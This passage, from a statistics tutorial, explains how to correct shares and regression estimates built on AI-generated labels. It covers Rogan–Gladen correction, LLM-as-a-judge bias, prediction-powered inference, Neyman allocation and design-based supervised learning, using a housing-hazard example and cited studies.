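The larger table takes more work, but its correction stays accurate when the mix of other reports changes. In this example, the false positive rate for serious hazards is 3.1%, and every false positive is a minor defect. If minor defects rose to 40% of reports, the measured share of serious hazards would rise to 7.6%. The two-category correction, still using 3.1%, would give 5.2%, while the three-category correction would give the correct 4%.

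People have to check enough reports from every true category to estimate each column. If the coder labels two categories in almost the same way, their columns are nearly the same, and inverting the matrix magnifies errors just as dividing by a small denominator does.

### When error rates carry over

All these corrections assume that the checked items have the same error rates as the items being counted. The true shares in the two sets can differ. If the agency checked reports only in district B, it could still use the sensitivity and false positive rate to correct the count in district A, as long as both rates were the same there.

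Precision does not carry over in this way. In district B, 66% of flagged reports and 0.65% of unflagged ones describe a hazard. Applying these percentages to district A gives a share of 3.7%, almost twice the true 2%, because hazards are rarer in A. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true share was 50% among the counted items and ranged from 25% to 75% among the checked ones. Of the corrections they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout.

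The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the count. For example, *Catching One in Five* reports a sensitivity of about 0.2 for kinds of defect, but correcting a count of defective turns in a conversation requires the sensitivity for turns. The paper therefore offers its correction, from a measured rate of 10% to a true rate of 29% to 56%, only as a rough illustration.

Measured error rates also depend on how the items are weighted. Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, so errors on popular content count for more. If its model errs more often on risky, widely seen content, an unweighted average of errors over a convenience sample gives the wrong rates for the correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends drawing the items used to measure error rates by the same random design as the main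 sample and applying the same weights.

### AI models as judges

AI developers often use one language model, called a judge, to mark a second model's answers as right or wrong. They then report the share marked right as the second model's accuracy. This share is an uncorrected estimate, like the agency's 6.48%.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With 1,000 answers and 200 human checks, the uncorrected confidence intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was near 75%, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

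They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They estimated how often each of six models wins, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes to measure its errors. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and the correction was not more precise than using the human votes alone for any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed. Stronger judges came closer, and on another benchmark, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's judgments was more precise than using the human labels alone.

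Because the correction allows the true share to change, a developer might measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can produce a false ranking. If two models share the same error rates, the same false positive rate is subtracted from both scores and cancels in the comparison:

corrected difference = measured difference ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

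If the judge is better than chance, this correction enlarges the difference between the models but never reverses it. So if the judge's errors put the models in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and widens the gap. Similarly, for the two districts with equal hazards but false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.04, correcting with city-wide error rates would widen the false gap from 1.9 points to 2.2, while correcting with each district's own rates would remove it.

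Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology and math questions with known answers. A positive difference means Gemma is more accurate.

| Questions | Judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 |
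| Math | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |

In biology, Gemma was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, so the correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing the uncorrected gap of −0.127 by Qwen's 0.38 gives the false gap of −0.33.

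Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but produced intervals too wide to be very informative. The interval for biology with Mistral Large ran from −0.635 to +0.528. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also analyzes the Rogan–Gladen estimator and, as Fiedler reports, finds that a refined form of prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human labels.

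Fiedler recommends reporting each model's denominator and the difference between the two, with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both models, but failing to find one does not show that sharing them is safe. In math, the intervals for the difference included zero with both judges, yet correcting with shared error rates still showed a significant gap between two almost equally accurate models.

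### Regression with only an outside audit

Correcting a regression is harder, because the best methods need checked items for which the outcome is also known. Often the only evidence of the coder's accuracy is an outside audit that used other items. Christensen and colleagues describe a study of charitable donations that inferred donors' ethnicity from their names. The researchers could measure the method's accuracy on North Carolina voter records, which list ethnicity but not donations.

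Battaglia and colleagues derive a correction for this case, in which the AI label is an explanatory variable. They estimate how far the errors shift the slope, then move the slope back by that amount. For a regression with no other explanatory variables, the formula, in the more general form that Christensen and colleagues use, comes to:

corrected slope = uncorrected slope × (1 + false alarms ÷ measured share + misses ÷ (1 − measured share))

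Here false alarms and misses are fractions of all items. Battaglia and colleagues assume that these fractions are equal, so their version needs only the fraction of false alarms. They also widen the confidence interval, because an error rate estimated from a small audit is uncertain.

In their simulation, 1.2% of 25,000 labels were wrong, and an audit of 1,000 items measured the errors. The uncorrected 95% interval contained the true slope about 5% of the time, and the corrected one close to 95%. Other papers use the audit to predict the true label from the AI label, then put the predictions in the regression. In the simulation, this method produced intervals that were too narrow. Those intervals shrink as the dataset grows, even though the predictions still rely on only 1,000 audited items.

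In 1.27 million US job ads from January 2022, the correction raised the average size of the estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs within an occupation from 0.226 to 0.337 on the log scale. Only 17% of the uncorrected estimates fell inside the corrected intervals.

### Correcting a regression with a bootstrap

Christensen and colleagues asked whether a bootstrap could do the same job. An ordinary bootstrap cannot, because it resamples the items together with their AI labels and reruns the regression as if those labels were true. The results therefore cluster around the uncorrected slope.

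The "fixed-label" bootstrap, a correction that treats the AI labels as the truth and then adds errors at the audited rates, can estimate the wrong bias. It adds false alarms only to items that the coder labeled negative, and those items may differ from the rest in the regression's other variables.

Their solution, the coupled-label bootstrap, creates both labels afresh:

1. Run the regression with the AI labels and keep its slopes and residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes.
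2. Redraw the false alarm and miss fractions at random, to reflect the size of the audit.
3. Give every item an artificial true label and an artificial AI label. The two disagree with the probabilities from step 2, which are the same for every item. Otherwise they agree, and nearly always match the item's actual AI label.
4. Create an artificial outcome from the slopes, the artificial true label and the item's residual multiplied by a random number.
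5. Regress the artificial outcome on the artificial AI label, and record how far the new slope is from the one used in step 4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times.

The average distance in step 5 estimates the bias, which the analyst subtracts from the original slope. The spread of the distances gives the confidence interval. When a category is rare, the artificial labels can vary noticeably more or less than the real ones, so Christensen and colleagues also rescale each result, a step they call rotation.

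They tested the methods on simulated data in which half of the items belonged to the category and the effect of another variable depended on the label. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value under the mildest errors they tried.

| Method | 8,000 items | 16,000 items | 32,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 15.5% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 15.5% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
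| Fixed-label bootstrap | 73.2% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| Coupled-label bootstrap without steps for audit size and rotation | 85.1% | 83.6% | 80.6% |
| Full coupled-label bootstrap | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Formula of Battaglia and colleagues | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The simulated coder was 98.9% accurate with 8,000 items and 99.4% accurate with 32,000. Coverage of the uncorrected intervals still fell, which fits the earlier result that such intervals have about the right width but the wrong center. The formula does nearly as well as the full bootstrap and is simpler to compute.

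### The remote-work wage study

Christensen and colleagues then applied the methods to 16,315 job ads for hotels and restaurants in San Diego. The coder had labeled 2.4% of the ads as remote. An audit of 1,000 ads put false alarms at 0.9% of all ads. Nobody measured the misses for this analysis. Christensen and colleagues assume that misses also come to 0.9%, because they see no reason to expect the coder to overcount or undercount.

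The uncorrected wage coefficient is 0.649 on the log scale, so remote ads offered about 1.9 times the pay of the others. The correction multiplies this coefficient by 1 + 0.009 ÷ 0.024 + 0.009 ÷ 0.976, or about 1.38. The corrected coefficient is 0.897, which corresponds to about 2.5 times the pay. The full bootstrap gives 0.899, with an interval from 0.752 to 1.062. The uncorrected interval, from 0.600 to 0.697, lies below the bootstrap interval. Controlling for occupation and full-time status lowers the estimates to 0.364 without correction and about 0.52 with it.

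The direction of this correction is more certain than its size, because the formula is a first-order approximation that works well only when errors are few compared with the category. The AI labels 2.4% of ads as remote, but false positives make up 0.9 percentage points of that, so precision is 62.5%. About 0.9% of the unflagged ads are also remote. By the exact formula for a mislabeled explanatory variable, the slope estimated from the AI labels is 61.6% of the true slope. Dividing the estimated slope of 0.649 by 0.616 gives a corrected slope of about 1.05, which the paper does not report. It implies that remote jobs pay 2.9 times as much as other jobs.

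The simulations also give reason to be cautious about the corrected intervals. When only 5% of items belonged to the category and about a third of the positive labels were wrong, the intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with the formula and 79% with the full bootstrap. In the San Diego data, an even larger fraction of the positive labels is wrong.

The formula's estimate depends far more on the false alarm figure than on the assumed number of misses. Doubling the misses to 1.8% of all ads moves the estimate only from 0.897 to 0.903. The false alarm figure is based on about nine ads in the audit. Its 95% interval is 0.5% to 1.7%, and over that range the exact formula gives estimates from 0.8 to 2.3.

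Both methods also assume that the coder's errors are unrelated to the part of pay that the regression leaves unexplained. This assumption failed in Farahat's LinkedIn data, because the remote jobs that the model missed paid more than those it caught. An outside audit that doesn't record wages can't detect such a pattern, however many ads it covers.

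## Correcting with prediction-powered inference

The corrections in the previous section estimate two error rates and then solve for the true share. An agency with a random human-checked sample can more simply measure how far off the AI labels are on average in the checked reports, then adjust the measured share by that amount. Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI.

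### The estimator

If each label is 1 for a serious hazard and 0 for none, the PPI estimate of a share is:

PPI estimate = average AI label over all items + average of (reference label − AI label) over the checked items

Suppose the agency checks 1,000 random reports. People find hazards in 46 of them, while the coder flagged 74 of the same 1,000. The average difference is (46 − 74) ÷ 1,000, or −2.8 percentage points. Adding this to the measured share of 6.48% gives an estimate of 3.7%. The human labels alone would give 4.6%, and the true share is 4%.

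The estimate is unbiased however bad the coder is, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Over all items, the average AI label plus the average of (reference label − AI label) equals the average reference label, which is the true share.
2. Over repeated random samples, the average of (reference label − AI label) in the checked items is, on average, equal to its average over all items.

Neither line depends on how good the coder is. If the coder flagged every report, the formula would return the estimate from the human labels alone.

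The coder's quality does affect the variance, for which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula:

variance = variance of (reference label − AI label) ÷ number of checked items + variance of AI labels ÷ number of AI-labeled items

The second term is tiny when the AI coder has labeled far more items than people have checked. In the housing example, the difference is −1 for the 2.88% of reports that are false alarms, +1 for the 0.4% that are misses, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.032, so 1,000 checks give a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. With the human labels alone it would be 0.62 points, so the 100,000 AI labels reduce it only slightly.

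### Giving the AI labels the right weight

The gain is small because PPI gives the AI labels full weight, although nearly half of the flagged reports are harmless. PPI++, a refinement from the same year, lets the analyst choose the weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = average reference label over the checked items + λ × (average AI label over all items − average AI label over the checked items)

This starts from the human labels and adjusts for the luck of the draw. The coder flagged 7.4% of the checked reports but only 6.48% of all reports, so the sample probably contains too many hazards. A weight of 1 gives the PPI estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI labels. The weight with the smallest variance is:

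best λ = covariance of reference and AI labels ÷ variance of AI labels

For yes/no labels, this is the coder's precision minus the share of hazards among unflagged reports, or 0.556 − 0.004 ≈ 0.55. Each extra flagged report in the sample means about 0.55 extra hazards on average, so PPI++ subtracts 0.55 for each one, while PPI subtracts 1.

| Method | Weight | Estimate from this sample | Standard error |
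|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 4.6% | 0.62 points |
| PPI | 1 | 3.7% | 0.57 points |
| PPI++ | 0.55 | 4.1% | 0.45 points |

With the best weight and many AI labels, the variance is approximately:

variance = variance of reference labels × (1 − squared correlation of reference and AI labels) ÷ number of checked items

The squared correlation here is 0.48, so the 1,000 checks are as informative as about 1,920 human labels without AI. The AI coder adds as much information as about 920 extra human labels. Chen and colleagues show that no other method of using yes/no labels does better in large samples.

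The Rogan–Gladen correction had a standard error of 0.64 points with slightly more checks. It is less precise than PPI because it allows the true share to differ between the checked reports and the rest, while PPI assumes both have the same share on average. PPI is therefore the better choice when the agency checks a fresh random sample. The agency still needs Rogan–Gladen when the error rates were measured on a different mix of reports, because the average error changes with the true share.

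### Correlation matters, accuracy does not

The value of a coder depends heavily on how common the category is. In the table, the housing coder's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its false positive rate at 0.03, assuming 1,000 checks and a very large number of AI labels. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| True share | Accuracy | Squared correlation | Human labels alone | PPI | PPI++ | Extra labels the coder is worth |
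|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 1% | 96.9% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 250 |
| 4% | 96.7% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 920 |
| 10% | 96.3% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1,940 |
| 50% | 93.5% | 0.76 | 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3,180 |

The AI coder is most accurate on the two rarest categories, but its labels are least useful there, and PPI without a tuned weight does worse than ignoring them. Song and colleagues give the general condition: when people check a small fraction of items, PPI beats human labels alone only if the variance of the AI labels is less than twice their covariance with the reference labels.

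Correction also changes which coder an agency should prefer. The coder with evenly divided errors, which got the city-wide total exactly right, has a squared correlation of only 0.33 and is worth about 490 extra labels. The housing coder has the same accuracy and a badly biased count, but it is worth almost twice as many extra labels. PPI++ removes the bias, so a coder's value depends on how well its labels separate hazards from other reports. F1 and kappa, which were poor guides for uncorrected counts, are better guides here, but the squared correlation is just as easy to compute and shows directly which coder to prefer.

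### How many items to check

Power analysis calculates how much data a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Chen and colleagues do this for PPI++ and derive a rule of thumb that AI labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. For a margin of error of plus or minus half a percentage point, the housing agency would need about 5,900 human labels without AI and about 3,100 with it. The agency can estimate the correlation beforehand from rough guesses of the true share, the sensitivity and the false positive rate.

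The saving varied across their three medical examples. Estimating average blood pressure required 187 measured patients without predictions and 142 to 149 with them. The saving was no larger because the squared correlations between predictions and measurements were only 0.22 to 0.26. For melanoma, which appeared in 1.8% of skin images, predictions reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed from 1,334 to 1,296 at best. The best melanoma model ranked a random melanoma image above a random harmless one 83% of the time, but its squared correlation was below 0.05.

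In the third example, which involved two types of pancreas cell, the best model had a squared correlation of 0.98, but the number of cells required fell only from 785 to 306. The study had only 500 cells with predictions alone, so noise in their average limited the gain. In the team's simulations, 10 to 20 AI-labeled items for each checked one were enough to get most of the benefit. An agency that already has more than that gains little by having AI label more reports.

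All these formulas assume reasonably large samples. Chen and colleagues found that they were least accurate below about 25 checks, where they were still usable but sometimes gave mildly optimistic results. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mani and others that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(checked items − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 checks and 0.03 with 1,000. The correlation must exceed it because the analyst estimates the weight from the same few labels, which adds noise.

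Even with more checks, the interval can be too narrow if errors are rare. Misses make up 0.4% of the housing reports, so a random sample of 300 has a 30% chance of containing none.

### Regression

A regression chooses the coefficients that minimize a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data, for example by the average squared error. PPI corrects the loss in the same way as it corrects a share:

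corrected loss = average loss over all items, using AI labels + average of (loss using reference labels − loss using AI labels) over the checked items

The analyst then minimizes the corrected loss. PPI++ multiplies every term that uses AI labels by λ, and the same recipe works for logistic regression. In a linear regression with the AI label as the outcome, the PPI result is approximately:

corrected slope = slope using AI labels, over all items + slope of (reference label − AI label), over the checked items

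In the example of two districts with equal hazards but false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the AI labels put district B 1.92 points above A. In the checked reports, the reference label minus the AI label averages −1.52 points in A and −3.44 in B. The second slope is therefore −1.92, which cancels the false gap, apart from sampling error. The agency did not have to know that the error rate differed between districts for this correction to work.

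When the AI label is an explanatory variable, the corrected loss may not have a single lowest point. Song and colleagues describe an alternative, predict-then-debias, which corrects the slope itself. It takes the slope from all AI labels, adds the slope from the reference labels in the checked sample, and subtracts the slope from the AI labels in that same sample. In the repair-cost example, the slope from all AI labels is 2,205. If the checked reports give 3,900 with reference labels and 2,150 with AI labels, the corrected slope is 2,205 + 3,900 − 2,150 = 3,955, close to the true 4,000.

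Gains in regression can be modest. In one of the house-price tests by Song and colleagues, with 1,000 checked homes and a model trained on 1,000 others, PPI's intervals were 1% to 11% wider than those from the true prices alone, while the PPI++ intervals were 1% to 8% narrower.

### What the method assumes

PPI needs no assumption about the coder's accuracy, but Song and colleagues list three other requirements. The checked items must be a random draw from the items being counted. The coder must not have learned from the checked items. Every variable that the coder or the regression uses must be available for every item. If some items were more likely than others to be checked, the correction needs weights.

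The agency cannot verify the first two requirements from the data, so it has to secure them when it draws the sample and sets up the coder. Song and colleagues also recommend publishing the estimate from human labels alone next to the PPI estimate. A large gap between the two would be a warning that the AI labels had changed the estimate as well as narrowing the interval. A narrow interval shows that the AI labels were informative, but not that they were accurate enough to use uncorrected.

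### A survey method from the 1970s

Statisticians had this estimator long before language models. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that PPI for a mean is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator from the same literature, and λ is the coefficient from regressing reference labels on AI labels. Survey statisticians used census or administrative records to predict an expensive measurement for everyone, took the measurement for a random sample, and corrected the average prediction using the average prediction error in the sample. Their estimates also stayed valid when the prediction model was wrong.

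The algebra shows this correspondence for means, and Song and colleagues report it too. The two approaches still differ in what they estimate. Survey sampling treats the 100,000 reports as a fixed list, so chance affects only which ones people check. PPI usually treats the reports as a sample from a larger population. The survey view fits the repair fund, which depends on the hazards in these particular reports. Its formula multiplies the variance of the errors by (1 − checked items ÷ all items) and drops the term for the AI labels, which lowers the standard error from 0.57 to 0.56 points. The choice matters more when people check a large part of the list.

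Mozer credits the PPI literature with extending the idea from means to regression coefficients, quantiles and other statistics, making the weight an explicit choice, offering a simple procedure for coders trained on the checked items, and providing convenient software. But Song and colleagues trace the correction of slopes to an earlier paper, from 2000, on studies that measure a cheap variable for everyone and an expensive one for only some.

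The older literature offers agencies tools that Mozer finds missing from PPI software. One is the design effect, here the variance of the corrected estimate divided by the variance from human labels alone. It is 0.52 for PPI++ in the housing example, and a value near 1 would mean the AI labels barely reduce the variance. Another is a 1934 rule for dividing a labeling budget, which assigns more checks to the groups where errors vary most.

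### One correction for two groups

Mozer also describes a trap for anyone who compares groups. Suppose the agency computes a single correction from all checked reports and adds it to both districts' measured shares. The same number then appears on both sides of the comparison:

corrected difference = (measured share B + correction) − (measured share A + correction) = measured share B − measured share A

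The pooled correction shifts both districts' shares by the same amount, so it cancels when the districts are compared, and the bias in the gap remains however many reports people check. In the districts with equal hazards, the correction is −2.48 points, which changes the shares from 5.52% and 7.44% to 3.04% and 4.96%. The city-wide average is now correct at 4%, but the false gap is still 1.92 points.

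The pooled correction even makes the split of the fund worse. District A should receive half, but it loses about 740,000 with uncorrected counts and 1.2 million after the pooled correction. The loss grows because subtracting the same amount from both shares makes their ratio more unequal.

Pooling the districts to estimate the correction can leave bias even when their error rates are equal. In the original example, the coder has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both districts, but the true shares are 2% in A and 6% in B. It overcounts by an average of 2.74 points in A and 2.22 in B, because A has more harmless reports to flag. After a pooled correction, the difference between the districts is still 3.48 points instead of 4, and B still loses about 325,000.

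Replacing AI labels with human labels only for the checked reports hardly helps either. By Mozer's formula, checking 1% of the reports in each group removes 1% of the bias in the comparison.

The remedy is to compute the correction separately for each group, using only that group's checked items. A regression that includes district as an explanatory variable, as in the example above, does this automatically. Mozer is mainly concerned with randomized trials in which machines score texts. If a writing course makes essays more structured, a language model may score the essays of students who took the course more reliably than the others. A pooled correction would then count the difference in errors as an effect of the course.

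Correcting each district separately is less precise, because each correction uses only part of the human-checked sample. With 500 checks in each district and true shares of 2% and 6%, PPI++ gives district B's allocation a standard error of about 530,000, compared with 670,000 from the human labels alone. Both are large for a fund of 10 million. District A has fewer hazards, so errors in counting them affect the split more. Moving checks to A, so that it has about 690 and B has 310, would lower the standard error to about 490,000. The pooled correction would look far more precise, but only because its uncertainty cancels along with the correction.

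### Getting more out of the same checks

Since the gain depends on the correlation, using the coder's output better can substitute for collecting more human labels. Several papers from 2026 propose different ways to do this, and all of them keep the correction based on human-checked items.

The easiest change is to store the model's probabilities. If the coder outputs only "hazard", a report it rates 51% likely to be a hazard gets the same label as one it rates 99% likely. Suppose the housing coder's probabilities split the flagged reports into two halves, one in which 90% are real hazards and one in which 21% are. Using those percentages as the AI labels for the flagged reports would raise the squared correlation from 0.48 to 0.68. The 1,000 checks would then give an estimate as precise as one from about 3,100 human labels, instead of 1,900.

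Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested the idea on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, then ran regressions with either the probabilities or the single most likely label. The probabilities gave smaller errors than the labels in only five of nine comparisons without human correction, but in all nine with PPI, where the errors were 3% to 21% smaller.

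Their results also show that a fixed weight can make estimates worse. On the protest data, PPI with single labels was no better than human labels alone, with typical errors of 5.2 to 5.4 points compared with 5.2. With probabilities, the errors fell to about 4.4. On the comments, PPI was worse than human labels alone for two of the three models, even with probabilities. A correction that first learned from the human labels how to use the AI output beat human labels alone every time. Using probabilities instead of single labels improved that method by at most 4%.

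*Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) presents a method for ratings on a scale that uses the human-checked items to learn how the true rating relates to the model's whole set of probabilities, including how spread out or lopsided they are. On wine scores, forest types and the politeness of online requests, it produced shorter intervals than PPI++, with coverage close to 95%. In theory, it offers no gain if the average rating implied by the model's probabilities already contains all the useful information. The method splits the checked items into three parts, so it suits projects with hundreds of checks better than those with dozens.

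An agency with many districts and few checks in each could instead combine data from all of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) studied whether chatbots change their answers about an election when the user mentions a race or party. It included 72 comparisons, each with 186 pairs of answers. GPT-5-mini scored how similar the answers in each pair were, and people rated 40 pairs per comparison.

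Emmenegger and colleagues use the other 71 comparisons to learn a curve that converts the model's score into the likely human score, rather than averaging the corrections across comparisons, which would repeat the pooling mistake. They then apply PPI to the converted scores, using only human ratings from the comparison in question. A badly fitting curve widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. On the human ratings, this method gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. Because the true averages were unknown, the team checked accuracy in a separate test that used one model's scores in place of the human ratings. The method had the smallest errors in that test.

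They also prove that the curve must be nonlinear to improve on PPI++ in large samples, because stretching or shifting the scores leaves the correlation unchanged. A yes/no label has only two values, and any conversion of two values is a stretch and a shift, so the housing agency could gain from this method only if it had stored probabilities. With 20 to 40 checks per comparison, tuning λ on the same labels made the intervals too narrow, and Emmenegger and colleagues fixed λ at 1 for their human ratings.

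Filtering helps when a coder's labels are informative for some items and misleading for others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the predictions rise with the true value in one half of the data and fall in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. Using them only in the half where they rise with the true value reduces the variance of the estimate. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the analyst applies the same filter to checked and unchecked items.

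Xu and Sun then estimated how often people preferred the answers of GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older OpenAI model, to those of its rivals. The true figure was 76%. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, agreed with the human verdict in 72% of comparisons, less often than if it had always picked the OpenAI model. The correlation was only 0.18, which by the rule of thumb saves about 3% of the human labels, and PPI++ helped only marginally. Xu and Sun then trained a simple classifier to predict from the text where the judge and humans would agree, and used the judge's verdicts only in those cases. This gave smaller errors than PPI++ at every sample size they tried, from 100 to 500 human labels. However, training the classifier also takes human labels, and setting some aside for it leaves fewer for the correction.

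## Correcting when items were checked with unequal probabilities

In a simple random sample of 1,000 housing reports, the coder labels about 935 as harmless, almost all of them correctly. It flags only about 65, but nearly half of those flags are wrong. Checking a larger share of the flagged reports therefore makes better use of the same work, provided the analyst then weights the results to account for the unequal checking rates.

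### Weighting by the sampling probability

The earlier design, with 500 checks among the 6,480 flagged reports and 500 among the 93,520 others, typically finds 278 hazards in the first group and two in the second. Pooling the 1,000 checks without weighting them would give a hazard share of 28%, seven times the true one.

To remove the distortion, the analyst divides each checked report's label by the report's probability of being sampled, which is 500 ÷ 6,480 for a flagged report. This is the same as multiplying the labels by the weights of about 13 and 187 used earlier.

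estimated hazards = 278 × 12.96 + 2 × 187.04 ≈ 3,977

The estimated share is 3.98%, and the true share is 4%. Statisticians call the technique inverse-probability weighting and the resulting total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The estimator is unbiased because a hazard with a 1-in-187 chance of being checked adds 187 to the count when it is checked and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses the same estimator to measure a language model's average error on a test set from a small number of labeled items.

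Weighting the coder's errors instead of the human labels gives the same number here. The agency starts with the 6,480 flagged reports, subtracts 13 for each of the 222 false alarms, and adds 187 for each of the two misses.

Sampling probabilities can also depend on the amount of money at stake. Koomullil grouped grant descriptions by how three language models had voted on them, then drew a sample. Within each group, a description of a grant worth ten times as much had ten times the chance of selection and a tenth of the weight, so each description drawn at random represented the same amount of money.

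### Dividing the checks between groups

The precision of the estimate depends on how the agency divides its checks:

variance = sum over groups of (group's fraction of all items)² × hazard share × (1 − hazard share) ÷ checks in the group

Hazards make up 55.6% of the flagged reports and 0.43% of the others, which gives these standard errors:

| Flagged reports checked | Unflagged reports checked | Standard error |
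|---|---|---|
| 65 | 935 | 0.45 points |
| 200 | 800 | 0.31 points |
| 345 | 655 | 0.29 points |
| 500 | 500 | 0.31 points |
| 800 | 200 | 0.45 points |
| 900 | 100 | 0.62 points |

The top row shows the average make-up of a simple random sample, and its standard error matches that of PPI++. Dividing the checks equally is as precise as making about 2,100 random checks with PPI++. The allocation in the bottom row is no more precise than 1,000 random human labels without any AI.

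The best split, 345 checks of flagged reports and 655 of reports the coder passed, follows the 1934 rule now known as Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) states that the number of checks in a group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. Because 99.6% of passed reports are harmless, their labels have a standard deviation of 0.065, about an eighth of the 0.497 among flagged reports. But the passed group is 14 times as large, so it needs nearly twice as many checks in total. The agency still checks flagged reports at more than seven times the rate.

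An agency knows the group sizes in advance but usually has to estimate the standard deviations. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses ten checks per group as a pilot and divides the remaining checks by Neyman's rule. It adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot result so that no group appears to have zero variation. Without this adjustment, a pilot of ten unflagged reports would usually contain no hazards, and the group would receive no further checks under the rule.

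Ten checks are still too few to estimate the rate of such a rare event. The adjusted pilot estimate of the share of hazards among unflagged reports would be 4.5%, ten times too high, and the agency would assign about 850 of the 1,000 checks to those reports. The standard error would be about 0.34 percentage points. The agency would do better to split the checks using rough error rates from an earlier test, or to divide them equally.

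*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal sampling saves the most when a model predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others. The saving also grows with the size of the well-predicted group, because uniform sampling would place many checks there for little gain. Both conditions hold in the housing example.

For the repair fund, the agency should divide the reports into four groups by district and by whether they were flagged. With 250 checks in each group, the standard error of district B's allocation is about 340,000, compared with 530,000 for PPI++ with 500 random checks per district. The best division of the same 1,000 checks puts 64% of them in district A and lowers the standard error to about 310,000.

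### A few heavy reports

The weakness of the 500/500 design is that each missed hazard in the sample has a weight of 187, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated share by 0.19 points.

In about 12% of draws, people find no missed hazards. The estimate is then typically 3.6%. The variance formula assigns no variation to a group without observed hazards, so the 95% interval runs only from 3.3% to 3.9%, which excludes the true share. But up to 0.6% of the unflagged reports, or about 560, could plausibly be hazards even if people find none in the 500 they check. An agency that finds none should report this possible undercount next to the interval. If people check 655 unflagged reports instead, the chance of finding none falls to 6%, and each missed hazard they find represents 143 reports instead of 187.

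### Design-based supervised learning

An analyst could run a weighted regression on the checked reports alone, but that would ignore the AI labels on the other 99,000. In 2023, Naoki Egami, Musashi Hinck, Brandon Stewart and Hanying Wei published a method that uses both, called design-based supervised learning, or DSL. When the AI label is the regression outcome, it works as follows:

1. Draw the human-checked sample with known probabilities, and divide all items at random into groups called folds, for example five.
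2. For each fold, train a model on the checked items in the other folds. The model predicts the reference label from the AI label and any other data available for every item, such as the district or a second coder's label. Use it to make a prediction for every item in the fold left out.
3. Compute a corrected outcome for every item: prediction + (1 if checked, 0 if not) ÷ sampling probability × (reference label − prediction).
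4. Run the planned regression on the corrected outcomes, with standard errors that allow the outcomes to vary more for some items than for others.

If the model in step 2 uses only the housing coder's label, it predicts about 0.56 for flagged reports and 0.004 for the others. The 500/500 design then gives these corrected outcomes:

| | Not checked | Checked, hazard | Checked, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
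| Flagged | 0.56 | 6.3 | −6.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.004 | 186 | −0.7 |

None of these numbers makes sense as a label for a single report, but each report's corrected outcome equals its reference label on average over repeated draws:

probability × [prediction + (reference label − prediction) ÷ probability] + (1 − probability) × prediction = reference label

The prediction cancels out, so it can be arbitrarily wrong without biasing the result in large samples. Only the sampling probability has to be right, and the agency sets that. Better predictions narrow the interval because they leave smaller errors to weight. The folds ensure that no model predicts an item whose label was in its training data.

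The corrected outcome is right on average for every report, and therefore within each district, so DSL removes a false gap between A and B just as PPI does. The same substitution works in logistic regression, but some software rejects outcomes below 0 or above 1, so the analyst may need a program written for DSL.

### Mislabeled explanatory variables

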